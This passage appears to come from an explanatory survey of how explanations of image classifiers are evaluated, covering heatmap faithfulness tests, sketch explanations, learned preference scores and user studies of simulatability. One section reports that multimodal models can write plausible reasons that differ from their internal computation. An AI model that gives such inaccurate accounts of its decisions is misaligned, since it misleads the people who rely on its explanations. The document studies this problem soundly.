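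Weights can be added. If the probability of lacking a warm-coloured chest is 0.9 for a Savannah sparrow and 0.15 for a Le Conte's sparrow, the ratio is 6 and the weight is about 1.8. If the two features are independent within each species, the weights total 3.3, a ratio of 27. If they aren't, the second weight has to take the first feature into account.

The method also separates the evidence in the photo from how common each label is. By Bayes' rule,

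$$\log \frac{P(h \mid e)}{P(h' \mid e)} = \log \frac{P(h)}{P(h')} + \text{woe}(h/h' : e)$$

If both species are equally common, the stripes alone make the odds 4.5 to 1 for "Savannah", a probability of about 82%. If Le Conte's is nine times as common, the first term is about −2.2, the sum is −0.7, and "Le Conte's" is still twice as likely. An explanation that shows only the final probability would hide that the stripes favored "Savannah".

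To explain the classifier, the probabilities have to describe its behaviour, so they can't come from a field guide. If the classifier doesn't compute them itself, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues estimate them from its predicted labels. In the example, 0.9 would then mean that 90% of the photos the classifier labels "Savannah" show a striped chest. But the resulting explanation can be wrong. Suppose the classifier looks only at the grass, which usually differs between the two species' habitats. Most of the photos it labels "Savannah" will still show striped chests, so if grass isn't among the features, the stripes will get a large positive weight although they played no part in the decision.

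With 200 species, a contrastive explanation has 199 possible foils. The method rules out groups of labels in steps. If each step removes about half of the remaining labels, it takes around eight steps to reach one species. The method can combine pixels into patches, but estimating the probabilities for images is difficult. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues called its use on such data "currently limited".

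They tested the method with ten machine-learning practitioners. A classifier used 59 features of a news article, such as its length and number of links, to predict which of six categories it belonged to. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, participants answered questions about the predictions using the explanations. Seven of the ten had trouble with prior probabilities, the first term in the equation above, and most of them ignored these probabilities or used them wrongly in the tutorial. They could still answer the later questions for which the probabilities mattered. Two participants gave wrong answers because they confused a negative weight with a negative feature value. When asked why the classifier had not chosen certain categories, seven answered correctly using the step-by-step explanations, which one participant called a "story of how the prediction was made".

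Nobody in the study worked without the explanations, so it didn't measure how much they helped. The participants had 1 to 20 years of experience in machine learning. If most of them struggled with prior probabilities, an interface for birdwatchers should probably say "Le Conte's is much more common here" and leave out the logarithms.

### When the criteria conflict

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues ask for explanations that rule out every alternative but contain only the most relevant facts. Ruling out the alternatives in steps makes this easier, but the explanation still has to leave out some facts, and those may include the one that decided the label.

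A classifier might distinguish Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows by adding up the evidence for "Savannah". In one photo, the streaked chest contributes 1.5, the white throat 1.2, the dry grass behind the bird 1.1 and the buff face −2.9. The total is 0.9, so the label is "Savannah". An explanation limited to the two strongest reasons in favour would include the chest and throat but omit the grass, without which the total would be −0.2 and the label would change. This omission matters little to a beginner who wants to learn what Savannah sparrows look like, but it would keep a developer from seeing that the label depends on the background.

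The conflict between truth and prior beliefs is worse, because it arises exactly when the classifier has learned to use something no person would. "Because of the grass" is then the truthful answer, but also the one a birdwatcher is most likely to reject. Most students in the husky experiment did accept snow as a reason, but they had studied machine learning.

Molnar suggests changing the model so that it agrees with people's beliefs, for example by preventing a house-price model from lowering its estimate because a house is bigger. He expects this to reduce accuracy. Changing the model is still better than changing only the explanation, which would leave the classifier using grass while people were told it used throats. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that someone could mislead people this way deliberately, by giving an acceptable reason for a decision so that the person affected doesn't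 contest it. A short explanation that fits what people already believe would suit that purpose well.

### Explaining with a sketch

*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, June 2026) goes further than most systems to meet the demand for simple and familiar explanations. It replaces the heatmap with a line drawing that keeps only the lines relevant to the label. Zhang and colleagues developed it mainly for a classifier of facial expressions that first predicts muscle movements, such as a raised inner eyebrow, and then uses them to choose between six expressions.

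SketchXplain makes a Grad-CAM heatmap for each muscle movement and combines the maps according to how much each movement contributes to the predicted expression. It extracts lines from the photo and gives more weight to those in the highlighted regions. It then adjusts 24 curved strokes over 1,000 rounds until CLIP rates the drawing as similar to both the photo and the name of the predicted expression. This takes about ten seconds. Darker strokes mark the more important parts. A sketch of the Savannah sparrow might show the streaks on its chest and the edge of its throat and omit the grass.

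In the main experiment, 176 of the 466 people recruited online passed a screening test and completed 72 trials each. In each trial, a picture appeared for between 33 and 167 milliseconds. The picture was the photo, a heatmap alone, the photo with only the important regions visible, a simple outline of the face, a sketch from an existing method called CLIPasso, or a sketch from SketchXplain. Participants then chose the expression and up to three facial cues they had seen.

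When people saw an image for only 33 milliseconds, they matched the classifier's label more often with SketchXplain than with the photo (p = 0.007), and the plain outline also beat the photo. With more time, the photo did best. At all longer durations, people recalled more of the relevant cues from SketchXplain than from any other format except the full photo (p < 0.0001). The heatmap came last, but it was shown without the photo underneath, which left little more than a coloured blob and isn't how people normally see heatmaps. The partly masked photo is a fairer comparison, and SketchXplain also beat it on recall.

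The sketches communicate quickly, but participants had to say which expression the picture showed, which Zhang and colleagues distinguish from predicting what the classifier would say. They didn't test whether people could spot the classifier's mistakes, and the method may make those mistakes harder to spot. It pulls each drawing towards the predicted label, so a sketch of a sad face that the classifier had labelled "angry" could look angrier than the photo. The training also penalises heatmaps that highlight places far from where a muscle movement belongs. This makes the explanation fit people's expectations better, but could hide that the classifier was using other parts of the image.

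Zhang and colleagues also interviewed ten people without clinical training who looked for signs of melanoma in photos of skin lesions, using explanations drawn over the photos in different formats. One said that SketchXplain's broken lines helped confirm an irregular border, and another said that the strokes took longer to understand than a plain outline. The interviews didn't measure whether the sketches improved anyone's diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that differences between formats may shrink when people have time to reason, as they usually do when checking a mole or a photo of a sparrow.

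## Faithful to the model or convincing to the viewer

An explanation can be easy to read and still misrepresent the classifier. Three properties of explanations are easily confused: faithfulness (how closely the explanation reflects what drove the model's output), plausibility (how convincing it looks to a person), and understandability (how easily that person can follow it).

The full list of a network's weights is faithful but unreadable. An outline of a sparrow is easy to understand and looks like a good reason for the label "Savannah", but it is unfaithful if the classifier used the grass. An explanation can also be understandable but implausible. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, give the example of a heatmap that highlights a dog to explain the label "cat". Viewers can see what it marks, but they will reject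 it as a reason even if it is faithful.

People can judge plausibility and understandability by looking at the explanation. To judge faithfulness, someone has to experiment on the model.

### Hiding the pixels that matter

If a heatmap is faithful, hiding the regions it ranks highest should make the classifier's score fall quickly. In the deletion test, software turns pixels black from highest rank to lowest and records the score after each step. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the photo and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good ranking makes the score rise quickly.

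Suppose a classifier gives a photo a score of 0.90 for "Savannah". The grass contributes 0.50 of this, the chest 0.15, the throat 0.10 and the face 0.05, and the score is still 0.10 when all four are hidden. Heatmap A ranks the grass first, then the chest, throat and face. Heatmap B ranks the chest first, then the throat, face and grass.

| Patches hidden | Score with A's order | Score with B's order |
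|---|---|---|
| one | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| two | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| three | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| four | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| average | 0.225 | 0.525 |

The lower average is better, so A wins, although most birdwatchers would find B more convincing.

The usual objection is that a sparrow with its chest blacked out looks like nothing in the training set, so the score may fall because the hole itself disrupts the network, even if the network doesn't rely on the chest. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, by Müller, Thoß and colleagues, provides some evidence for this. In their experiments, people and a network classified photos with 95% of the area blacked out. The network did much worse when the visible part was scattered blobs than when it was a connected region, even though the two selections overlapped considerably. People recognised both about equally well. Müller and colleagues suspect that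 the fragmentation itself caused the network's errors, but they didn't test this separately.

Removal tests can also contradict each other. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation traces the score back to individual pixels and keeps only the positive signals, so its maps look like fine line drawings. It came first on deletion and last on insertion, although both tests are supposed to measure faithfulness.

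Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, score heatmaps without removing parts of the image or marking the right region by hand. They arrange four training images in a two-by-two mosaic, two with the label being explained and two with other labels. For a sparrow classifier, these could be two Savannah sparrows, a gull and a wren. The score, which they call precision, is the share of the heatmap's positive values that falls on the two Savannah sparrow photos.

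The mosaic test assumes that the evidence for a label lies mainly in the images with that label. If the classifier relies on grass for that label and the wren, which has a different label, is sitting in some, a faithful heatmap will highlight part of the wren's photo and score lower. Fresz and colleagues also propose checking whether such a score is reliable before using it to choose a method. If Grad-CAM scores above LIME on one photo and below it on the next, the average ranking is of little use for predicting which will score higher on another photo.

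### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a more basic test. A heatmap that explains a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back toward the input, and compared the heatmaps before and after.

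Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed the test. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, a more detailed variant of Grad-CAM, hardly changed even when no learned weights were left. The fine detail that made those maps attractive was therefore weak evidence of what the network had learned.

Some other methods, including Integrated Gradients, gave mixed results. For a test photo of a junco, the Integrated Gradients map still showed a recognisable outline of the bird after the experimenters had randomised several blocks of layers. Yet the pattern of positive and negative values had changed almost completely as soon as the top layers were randomised. Integrated Gradients multiplies its result by the photo's pixel values (measured from a neutral baseline), so shapes from the photo appear in the map whatever the network computes. Someone comparing the maps by eye could easily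 miss that the explanation had changed.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images whose labels they had shuffled. The network memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's answer. An edge detector, which uses no classifier, produces similar pictures.

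Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the test images may be the problem. A picture of a handwritten zero contains only the zero, so a trained network should use the digit and a random network may respond to it too. The two maps will then look alike even if the saliency method is working properly.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the image. In one, they placed two small photos side by side, each showing an object from a different group, such as an espresso and a baboon. They trained a network to name the object from the first group, here the espresso. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso with the trained network, but both objects with a random network. It passed the check on these tasks, as did the plain gradient, and Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the check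 may be too weak to tell the two methods apart.

This shows that Guided Backpropagation's maps can depend on the model. The finding is less useful to a birdwatcher, because most bird photos have one bird near the middle, and maps for trained and untrained networks look alike in such photos. Yona and Greenfeld also tested only two methods, mostly by showing example maps, and concentrated on random weights rather than shuffled labels. They accept that nobody should explain a model with a map that doesn't depend on it.

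Developers still run the weight-randomisation check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the heatmaps of a network that is interpretable by design, and reports that they change a great deal when the weights are randomised. Passing is weak evidence that a heatmap is faithful, however, because one that always highlighted the second most important region would also change with the weights.

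### Overlap with what people mark

Many studies score heatmaps by how well they match a region that people have marked. One version, the energy pointing game, measures what fraction of the heatmap's total intensity falls inside a box drawn around the object. If 80% of the intensity lies inside the box around a sparrow, the score is 0.8.

A score like this is higher when a heatmap matches the regions people consider important, whether or not the model uses those regions. For the husky classifier that relied on snow, a faithful heatmap would score much worse than an outline of the dog. The overlap score also can't be used to tell why a heatmap and people disagree. Müller and colleagues point out at least three possible causes: the network uses unsuitable regions, the heatmap is wrong about which regions the network uses, or people are wrong about which regions matter.

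One reply is that an accurate classifier usually gets its evidence from the object, so the box is a reasonable approximation of the region it used. The Dresden experiments offer some support for this. Müller and colleagues used 60 photos of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields. They showed only 5% of each photo, selected in one of four ways. Two of these used data from 25 people in an earlier study, who had either looked at the relevant regions while an eye tracker recorded their gaze or outlined those regions. The other two used Grad-CAM and XRAI, which divides the photo into segments and ranks them by the importance of their pixels.

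In the stricter of two classification experiments, 24 people saw a label and then a fragment of a photo, and said whether the two matched. Wrong labels always came from the same kind of scene as the photo, so "windmill" might appear before a piece of a lighthouse. The network that Grad-CAM and XRAI were explaining classified the same fragments. The table gives the network's top-five accuracy, the share of photos for which the correct label was among the five it rated most likely out of 365 labels.

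| How the visible 5% was chosen | People's errors, lighthouses and windmills | People's errors, offices and dining rooms | Network's top-five accuracy, lighthouses and windmills |
|---|---|---|---|
| where people looked | 4.0% | 6.2% | 35% |
| what people drew | 4.2% | 9.0% | 80% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 30% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 50% |

For lighthouses and windmills, the regions people drew were more useful to the network than those its heatmaps selected. Grad-CAM often marked the lower part of the building and left out the more distinctive top. A heatmap that disagreed with the drawings for these buildings may well have been missing something the network could use.

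The defence works only for some images. The network recognised none of the offices or dining rooms from 5% of the photo, and once about a quarter was visible, it did better with XRAI's selection than with the drawings. Even when the network can recognise an image from a fragment, it may not have relied on that fragment in the full photo. The assumption that the evidence lies on the object also fails for classifiers like the husky one, which developers most need to catch. Overlap is safer to use when the experimenter has built the task so that only one region can decide the label, as Yona and Greenfeld did with the espresso.

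The table also makes it hard to call one heatmap method more readable than another. Grad-CAM caused twice as many errors as XRAI on lighthouses and windmills, but XRAI caused more than twice as many as Grad-CAM on rooms. In a third experiment, 32 people rated how well each fragment showed its category, and their ratings followed much the same pattern. Anyone who sees the whole photo can recognise a lighthouse without a heatmap, and Müller and colleagues stress that they can't say whether heatmaps are useful, because everyone in their experiments worked with one.

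### When the scores meet people

Automatic scores cost far less than a user study and would be more attractive if they predicted how well people do with an explanation. Kares and colleagues tested this with 166 graduates in information or communication technology. Each person saw heatmaps from one of the three methods. In each of 12 rounds, they looked at three photos from one class, each with its heatmap. They then estimated what percentage of that class the classifier gets right and predicted which of six more photos it would label correctly.

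The best method differed across the three kinds of evaluation. Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of seven automatic metrics. People with Grad-CAM made the most accurate estimates, off by about 18 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for Guided Backpropagation and 21 for LIME. Satisfaction and trust didn't differ significantly between the groups. Grad-CAM's advantage is small, and because every group saw heatmaps, we can't tell whether any of the three methods helped.

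Kares and colleagues then checked whether people made better estimates from heatmaps with better automatic scores, and found that they sometimes did. Better deletion scores went with smaller errors for Guided Backpropagation and LIME, and more overlap with the object's box went with smaller errors for Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. But for LIME, better insertion scores went with larger errors. Designers also usually want a heatmap to stay the same when the photo changes slightly, but people in the Grad-CAM and LIME groups made better estimates with the less stable maps.

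These reversals may not be real effects. Everyone saw the same 12 classes, and the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between classes. A class with unstable heatmaps and an easily guessed accuracy could produce a reversal without the instability helping anyone. Kares and colleagues also ran 21 analyses, one for each score and method, so a few misleading results would be unsurprising. The same caution applies to the encouraging result for overlap. They also cite two earlier studies in which overlap didn't indicate how well people could judge whether a prediction was correct. Their data give no good reason to replace a user study with any of these scores.

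### Predicting what people like

Kazmierczak and colleagues instead trained a model to predict people's ratings directly. Their benchmark, PASTA, covers 1,000 images and 20 explanation methods, including heatmaps and concept-based explanations. Twenty-four trained annotators gave about 633,000 ratings on six questions. The questions included whether the explanation matched how they would explain the label themselves, whether they could trust it, whether it was easy to understand, and how much it changed when the image was altered. The annotators generally preferred heatmaps to lists of concepts.

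To compute the PASTA-score, software lays the heatmap over the photo, or turns the concepts into a sentence, and feeds the result to a pretrained vision-language model such as CLIP. A small network combines the output with the label and predicts the rating. On the question about matching one's own explanation, the best version's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the annotators' most common rating, where 1 is a perfect match. A single annotator reached 0.84, although this figure is somewhat inflated because the annotator's own rating counts towards the most common one. On ease of understanding, the best version reached 0.25 and a single annotator 0.72.

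Even a perfect version of this score would measure preference. Its inputs are the explanation, the photo and the label, with no information about how the classifier reached its answer. If one classifier used the sparrow's chest and another used the grass, the same heatmap of the chest would get the same score for both.

Kazmierczak and colleagues show what happens when preference is the only goal. They modified RISE, a method that hides random parts of a photo and favours the masks with which the classifier still gives the label a high score. Their version weights each mask by

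$$w = \lambda S_{\text{PASTA}} + (1 - \lambda) S_{\text{proba}}$$

where $S_{\text{proba}}$ is the classifier's score for the label and $S_{\text{PASTA}}$ is the predicted rating. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary RISE. With some weight on the rating, the heatmaps became slightly more precise. With $\lambda = 1$, they began to highlight invented regions and leave out real ones. Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that such an explainer ignores the model's behaviour.

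They also used the score to choose the best-liked of several explanations for each image, and reported that this didn't reduce faithfulness. The faithfulness correlation was 0.063 for the chosen explanations and 0.058 for the average method. Both values are close to zero, so faithfulness was already low without this selection.

Preference may be a poor guide to usefulness. In Kares and colleagues' study, participants with Grad-CAM made better estimates than the others but weren't noticeably more satisfied. The learned preference score does rate Grad-CAM well above Guided Backpropagation, in line with how people performed, but none of PASTA's six questions requires anyone to use an explanation. Such a score is best used to discard unreadable explanations from a set that has already passed a test of faithfulness.

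### Reasons written by the model

Written reasons from multimodal models are the hardest case, because they look plausible whatever the model did. The tests described so far are also difficult to apply to them, because a sentence doesn't provide the pixel ranking that a deletion test needs, and outsiders can't randomise the weights of a closed model.

*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4, Qwen3 VL 8B and Llama 4 Scout. In each trial, a model saw one or five labelled examples of each of two to four classes, then had to classify a new photo. The photos showed flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects. The models gave the label alone or with one of four kinds of explanation: a short text, a list of visible features, a set of if-then rules, or statements in a formal logic that software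 could check.

Average accuracy was 93.8% when the models gave no explanation, 93.6% when they gave an ordinary written reason, and 90.1% when they had to explain in formal logic. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that explaining is harder than predicting alone, but most of the drop with formal logic comes from Qwen, which fell from 95.1% to 83.0%. Gemini lost less than one percentage point, and Llama gained slightly. The result is mainly evidence that forcing a small model to use an unfamiliar format can reduce its accuracy.

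The findings about the quality of the reasons matter more to users. A model could name a flower correctly but give the wrong number of petals in its explanation. A user who checks only the label would then learn something false about the flower.

Another language model, GPT-5 thinking mini, acted as the judge and scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. Ordinary written reasons got 4.95 for comprehensibility but only 3.69 for naming features that distinguish the chosen class from the others. For a sparrow, "small, brown and streaky" would be easy to understand but would do little to rule out similar birds. The score for distinguishing features was the most consistently linked to correct labels, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.35 depending on the format. This link may be partly an artefact, because the judge saw the chosen label and could mark down reasons for a label it thought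 wrong. Three researchers also rated 192 of the trials and agreed fairly well with the judge on six of the nine criteria.

The judge saw the photo, the possible labels and the model's answer, so it could check whether a white throat was visible, but not whether the throat had affected the label. A model that used the grass to recognise the sparrow and then correctly described the bird's throat could get full marks. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite work by Barez and others arguing that a language model's written reasoning can differ from its internal computation.

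Testing faithfulness would require changing the photo. If the model writes that the bird is a Savannah sparrow "because it has a white throat", an experimenter could recolour the throat buff, change nothing else and run the model again. The edit has to look natural, or it is open to the same objection as the black squares. One photo isn't enough, because the streaked chest alone might keep the label unchanged even if the throat normally matters. Over many photos, though, if the explanations are faithful, altering the features they mention should change the label more often than altering equally large features they don't mention. If changing the grass changes the label more often than changing the throat does, the model's sentence about the throat describes the bird but explains the decision poorly.

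## Whether an explanation helps people predict the classifier

Researchers can check whether an explanation is faithful by editing a photo and running the model again, but they have to run an experiment with people to find out whether anyone learns from the explanation.

### What a fair test needs

To test what people have learned from an explanation, an experimenter needs to give them a task with right and wrong answers, such as predicting which label the classifier will give to the next photo. The experimenter can then compare their predictions with the classifier's actual labels. Asking whether a heatmap of a sparrow is clear would only collect opinions about the heatmap.

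Another group has to do the same task without explanations, and it should consist of different people. The original husky experiment had no such group.

A third group should get a placebo explanation, which looks real but contains no information about the classifier, such as a heatmap that marks whatever is most eye-catching in the photo. People may look longer or try harder just because they see a coloured overlay. If the placebo group improves as much as the group with real heatmaps, the content of the heatmaps can't be the reason. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that nearly any explanation that isn't obviously false will leave people more satisfied than no explanation. If so, a study that measures satisfaction without a placebo group will make almost every method look good.

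With a single placebo, researchers can only compare informative heatmaps with uninformative ones. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a more graded design, in which people predicted how a simulated AI would classify plots of data over time. Each plot had a heatmap that overlapped 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part that decided the answer, and each participant saw only one of these levels. This design can show how wrong a heatmap has to be before people's predictions get worse. It could also be used with photos if the experimenter knows which region decides the label.

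The participants should also resemble the intended audience. Testing an explanation on machine-learning students or people who know little about birds provides little evidence about whether it would help birdwatchers or ornithologists predict the classifier's output.

### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people at all

Most researchers classify evaluations with a three-level scheme that Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed in 2017. Stefanowski (2026) summarises the levels and their uses in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*.

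| Level | Who takes part | What it could be for the sparrow classifier |
|---|---|---|
| application-grounded | experts doing a real task in a real setting | surveyors use the classifier to count sparrows on a nature reserve |
| human-grounded | lay people doing a simplified task | online participants guess which of two labels the classifier will give |
| functionally grounded | nobody | software runs a deletion test on the heatmaps |

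A study at the nature reserve would provide the best evidence of usefulness, but it would be slow and expensive, and its result might not hold for another audience. An online experiment can compare eight groups in a few days, but its result applies to the reserve only if the simplified task requires the same abilities as the real one. Functionally grounded tests are the most common, but Stefanowski warns that good scores on them don't always mean an explanation is useful.

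A study that involves people doesn't necessarily show whether explanations are useful. Stefanowski also describes a survey in which 148 people, mostly students and research staff, saw up to six explanations of how a network had recognised an animal and picked up to two favourites. The team had redrawn all the explanations in one graphic style because the different formats had confused people in a pilot. Prototype explanations from ProtoPNet got 1,045 points, and RISE heatmaps got 643. Respondents had no task they could fail, so the points only show which explanations they preferred.

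### How often researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to search a large database of publications. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract, and 16 of these turned out to be off topic. The researchers read the remaining 237 and found that 128 had tested their method on people, which is 0.7% of the total. (A news article by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, gives the number as 126.)

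The true share is almost certainly higher. The search looked for "human" or "user" near words such as "test", "trial" and "interview", but not "study", so it would have missed abstracts that mentioned only a "user study". The total of 18,254 also includes papers that propose no explanation method. Suh and colleagues say that even if the search had missed nine out of ten studies, the share would rise only to 7%.

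Other counts suggest that user studies are uncommon but not as rare as "fewer than 1%" implies, at least at the leading conferences. Suh and colleagues themselves cite a review of 300 conference papers, one in five of which involved users. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) examined 617 papers from three major machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found user studies in 11% of them, while 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. A language model did the counting, and it agreed with the researchers on 22 of the 25 answers they checked.

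The quality of the studies is a bigger problem, because more studies with the same flaws would add little to what we know. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 left out the number of participants. Many of the 128 just asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative. In *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 papers with user studies and report that most lacked things like a comparison with a baseline or a placebo explanation. In most, the participants and settings also bore little resemblance to real users and real settings.

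Moshkovitz and colleagues think researchers invented explanation methods before deciding what they were for, which is the wrong order. They want each paper to define its goal precisely, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness, and evaluate the method in a concrete use that the paper names. They accept automatic scores as a cheap substitute for some user studies, but only once a score has been shown to predict how well people do the task.

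They discuss the objection that deep learning also produced its methods first and still lacks a theory. They answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress in its rising accuracy, and that explainability research has no such signal. Their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners is consistent with this answer. Twenty-six said that explanation methods had helped them at least moderately, though people who had good experiences with explanations may have been more likely to respond. Fifteen didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and only four had run a user study. A score for how much people learn about a classifier from an explanation would provide part of the missing signal.

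### Understanding as the ability to predict

The usual proposed measure of an explanation's usefulness is simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's output. Someone who understands how a classifier tells Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows should be able to predict how it will label the next photo, even when the label will be wrong.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the prediction task. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they first see an input with its output and explanation, and then predict what the model will do if the input changes. For example, they might see a photo labelled "Savannah" and be asked whether the label would change if the bird's white throat were buff.

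Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a forward simulation experiment in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed attention and comprehension checks. Each person worked on one of three pairs of labels, and each pair had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups each saw heatmaps from a different method. A baseline group saw no heatmaps, and a placebo group saw maps of what stands out visually in the photo, computed without the classifier.

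Participants first studied five photos, each with the classifier's label and, in seven of the groups, a map. They then predicted the classifier's label for seven new photos. They did this three times, with new photos each time, and could look back at the last five examples while predicting.

Colin and colleagues showed participants no heatmaps during the test because a heatmap can reveal the classifier's answer. For example, if a method always coloured the left half of the photo for "wolf" and the right half for "husky", people could predict every label without learning anything about how the classifier works.

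The participants also never learned which animal was really in a photo. Half of the husky and wolf photos were ones the classifier got wrong, so people who just named the animal would predict the classifier's answer correctly only half the time.

### Working out the score

Colin and colleagues measure how useful an explanation method is by dividing people's accuracy with explanations by their accuracy without them:

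$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x))}{P(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x))}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's label for a new photo $x$, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is what a person predicts after studying $K$ photos with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is what a person predicts after studying the same photos without explanations. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

For huskies and wolves, Colin and colleagues used the same network as the LIME experiment and trained it on similar photos, so it had learned to rely on the background. The results for Grad-CAM were:

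| Photos studied | Correct predictions without heatmaps | Correct predictions with Grad-CAM | Utility-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.7% | 77.6% | 1.39 |
| 10 | 66.2% | 85.7% | 1.29 |
| 15 | 62.9% | 84.1% | 1.34 |

Grad-CAM's overall score is 1.34, the average of the last column. In the final test, people with Grad-CAM predicted about 5.9 of the seven labels correctly, compared with 4.4 for people without heatmaps. This is strong evidence that heatmaps can help lay people discover that a classifier uses the background. It is better evidence than the original husky experiment because these participants had to apply what they learned to new photos.

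The two other methods that clearly beat the baseline were Occlusion, which covers parts of the photo and records how the score changes, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the photo.

### Leaves and foxes

In the second task, a classifier told the leaves of two plant families apart by details such as their veins or edges. The third task used ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet photos of red foxes and kit foxes. The network often confuses these two species, and it had mislabelled half of the photos participants saw.

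| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Saliency (plain gradient) | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The plain gradient had been among the worst methods on huskies and wolves, but it was among the best on leaves. Grad-CAM's score of 1.10 on leaves wasn't significantly better than the baseline. Colin and colleagues suggest that each method suits features of a certain size. Grad-CAM's coarse cells can show that a classifier uses snow, but a leaf vein is much thinner than a cell. The plain gradient produces detailed maps, but they look like scattered noise when the classifier relies on a large area of background.

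Scores from different tasks aren't directly comparable, because each is a ratio to baseline accuracy. People without heatmaps already predicted 70% to 79% of the leaf labels correctly, so even perfect predictions would have scored only about 1.33 on that task, slightly less than Grad-CAM scored on huskies and wolves. With Grad-CAM, people achieved 54% of the possible improvement over the baseline on huskies and wolves, and 30% on leaves. Grad-CAM was still less useful on leaves by this measure, but the difference is smaller than in the original scores.

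The placebo scores are all close to 1, so the improvement on huskies and wolves came from what the heatmaps showed rather than from simply having a map to look at. Colin and colleagues also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but their data support this only weakly. The placebo group did slightly better than the baseline on leaves, and the paper doesn't report that the placebo was significantly worse on either of the other tasks.

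### Why heatmaps failed on the foxes

On the fox task, no method did better than showing no heatmap. Colin and colleagues considered three possible reasons. One was that the heatmaps were unfaithful to the classifier, but the fox heatmaps did not have unusually poor deletion scores, and across the other two tasks the methods with the best scores were among the least useful. Another was that the heatmaps were too complex. The researchers estimated each heatmap's complexity from the size of its compressed image file, and the fox heatmaps did not differ notably from the others on this measure either.

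Colin and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a heatmap shows people where to look but not what to look for, as with the sparrow's chest. To test this, they used software that estimates how similar two image patches look to people, and compared the highlighted regions of the two classes. The more similar these regions were, the less the heatmaps helped, and the regions were very similar for the foxes.

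This explanation is plausible, but the correlation rests on only three tasks, and the fox and husky tasks also differ in how simple the classifier's rule is. The husky classifier had one simple rule that people could find in 15 photos. ResNet-50 may have no such rule for foxes, particularly in photos it gets wrong. If its mistakes come from many small features that differ from photo to photo, telling people "what" as well as "where" wouldn't help them much. An experiment could test this with a classifier that distinguishes foxes by a single known feature, such as ear shape. If heatmaps still didn't help people predict the classifier's answers, the missing "what" would be the likely cause.

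### Predicting whether a network will find the cat

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports an earlier experiment that used a classifier without a planted rule. In it, 64 people with a technical background had to predict whether a VGG-16 network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photos. The network had learned to detect 20 kinds of object and was moderately accurate.

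For every photo, participants could study 12 similar examples. In six the network had correctly detected the animal, in three it had missed the animal, and in three it had detected one that wasn't there. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps on these examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the output score back through the network, layer by layer, until each pixel has a share. The test photos had no heatmaps, as in Colin and colleagues' study. Independently of the heatmaps, half of the participants saw the network's scores for the examples.

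Participants who saw heatmaps correctly predicted 60.7% of the outcomes, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045). This is less than one extra correct answer over 14 photos. Seeing the scores made no significant difference. The study had no placebo group, so the heatmap group's advantage may have come partly from paying more attention to the examples.

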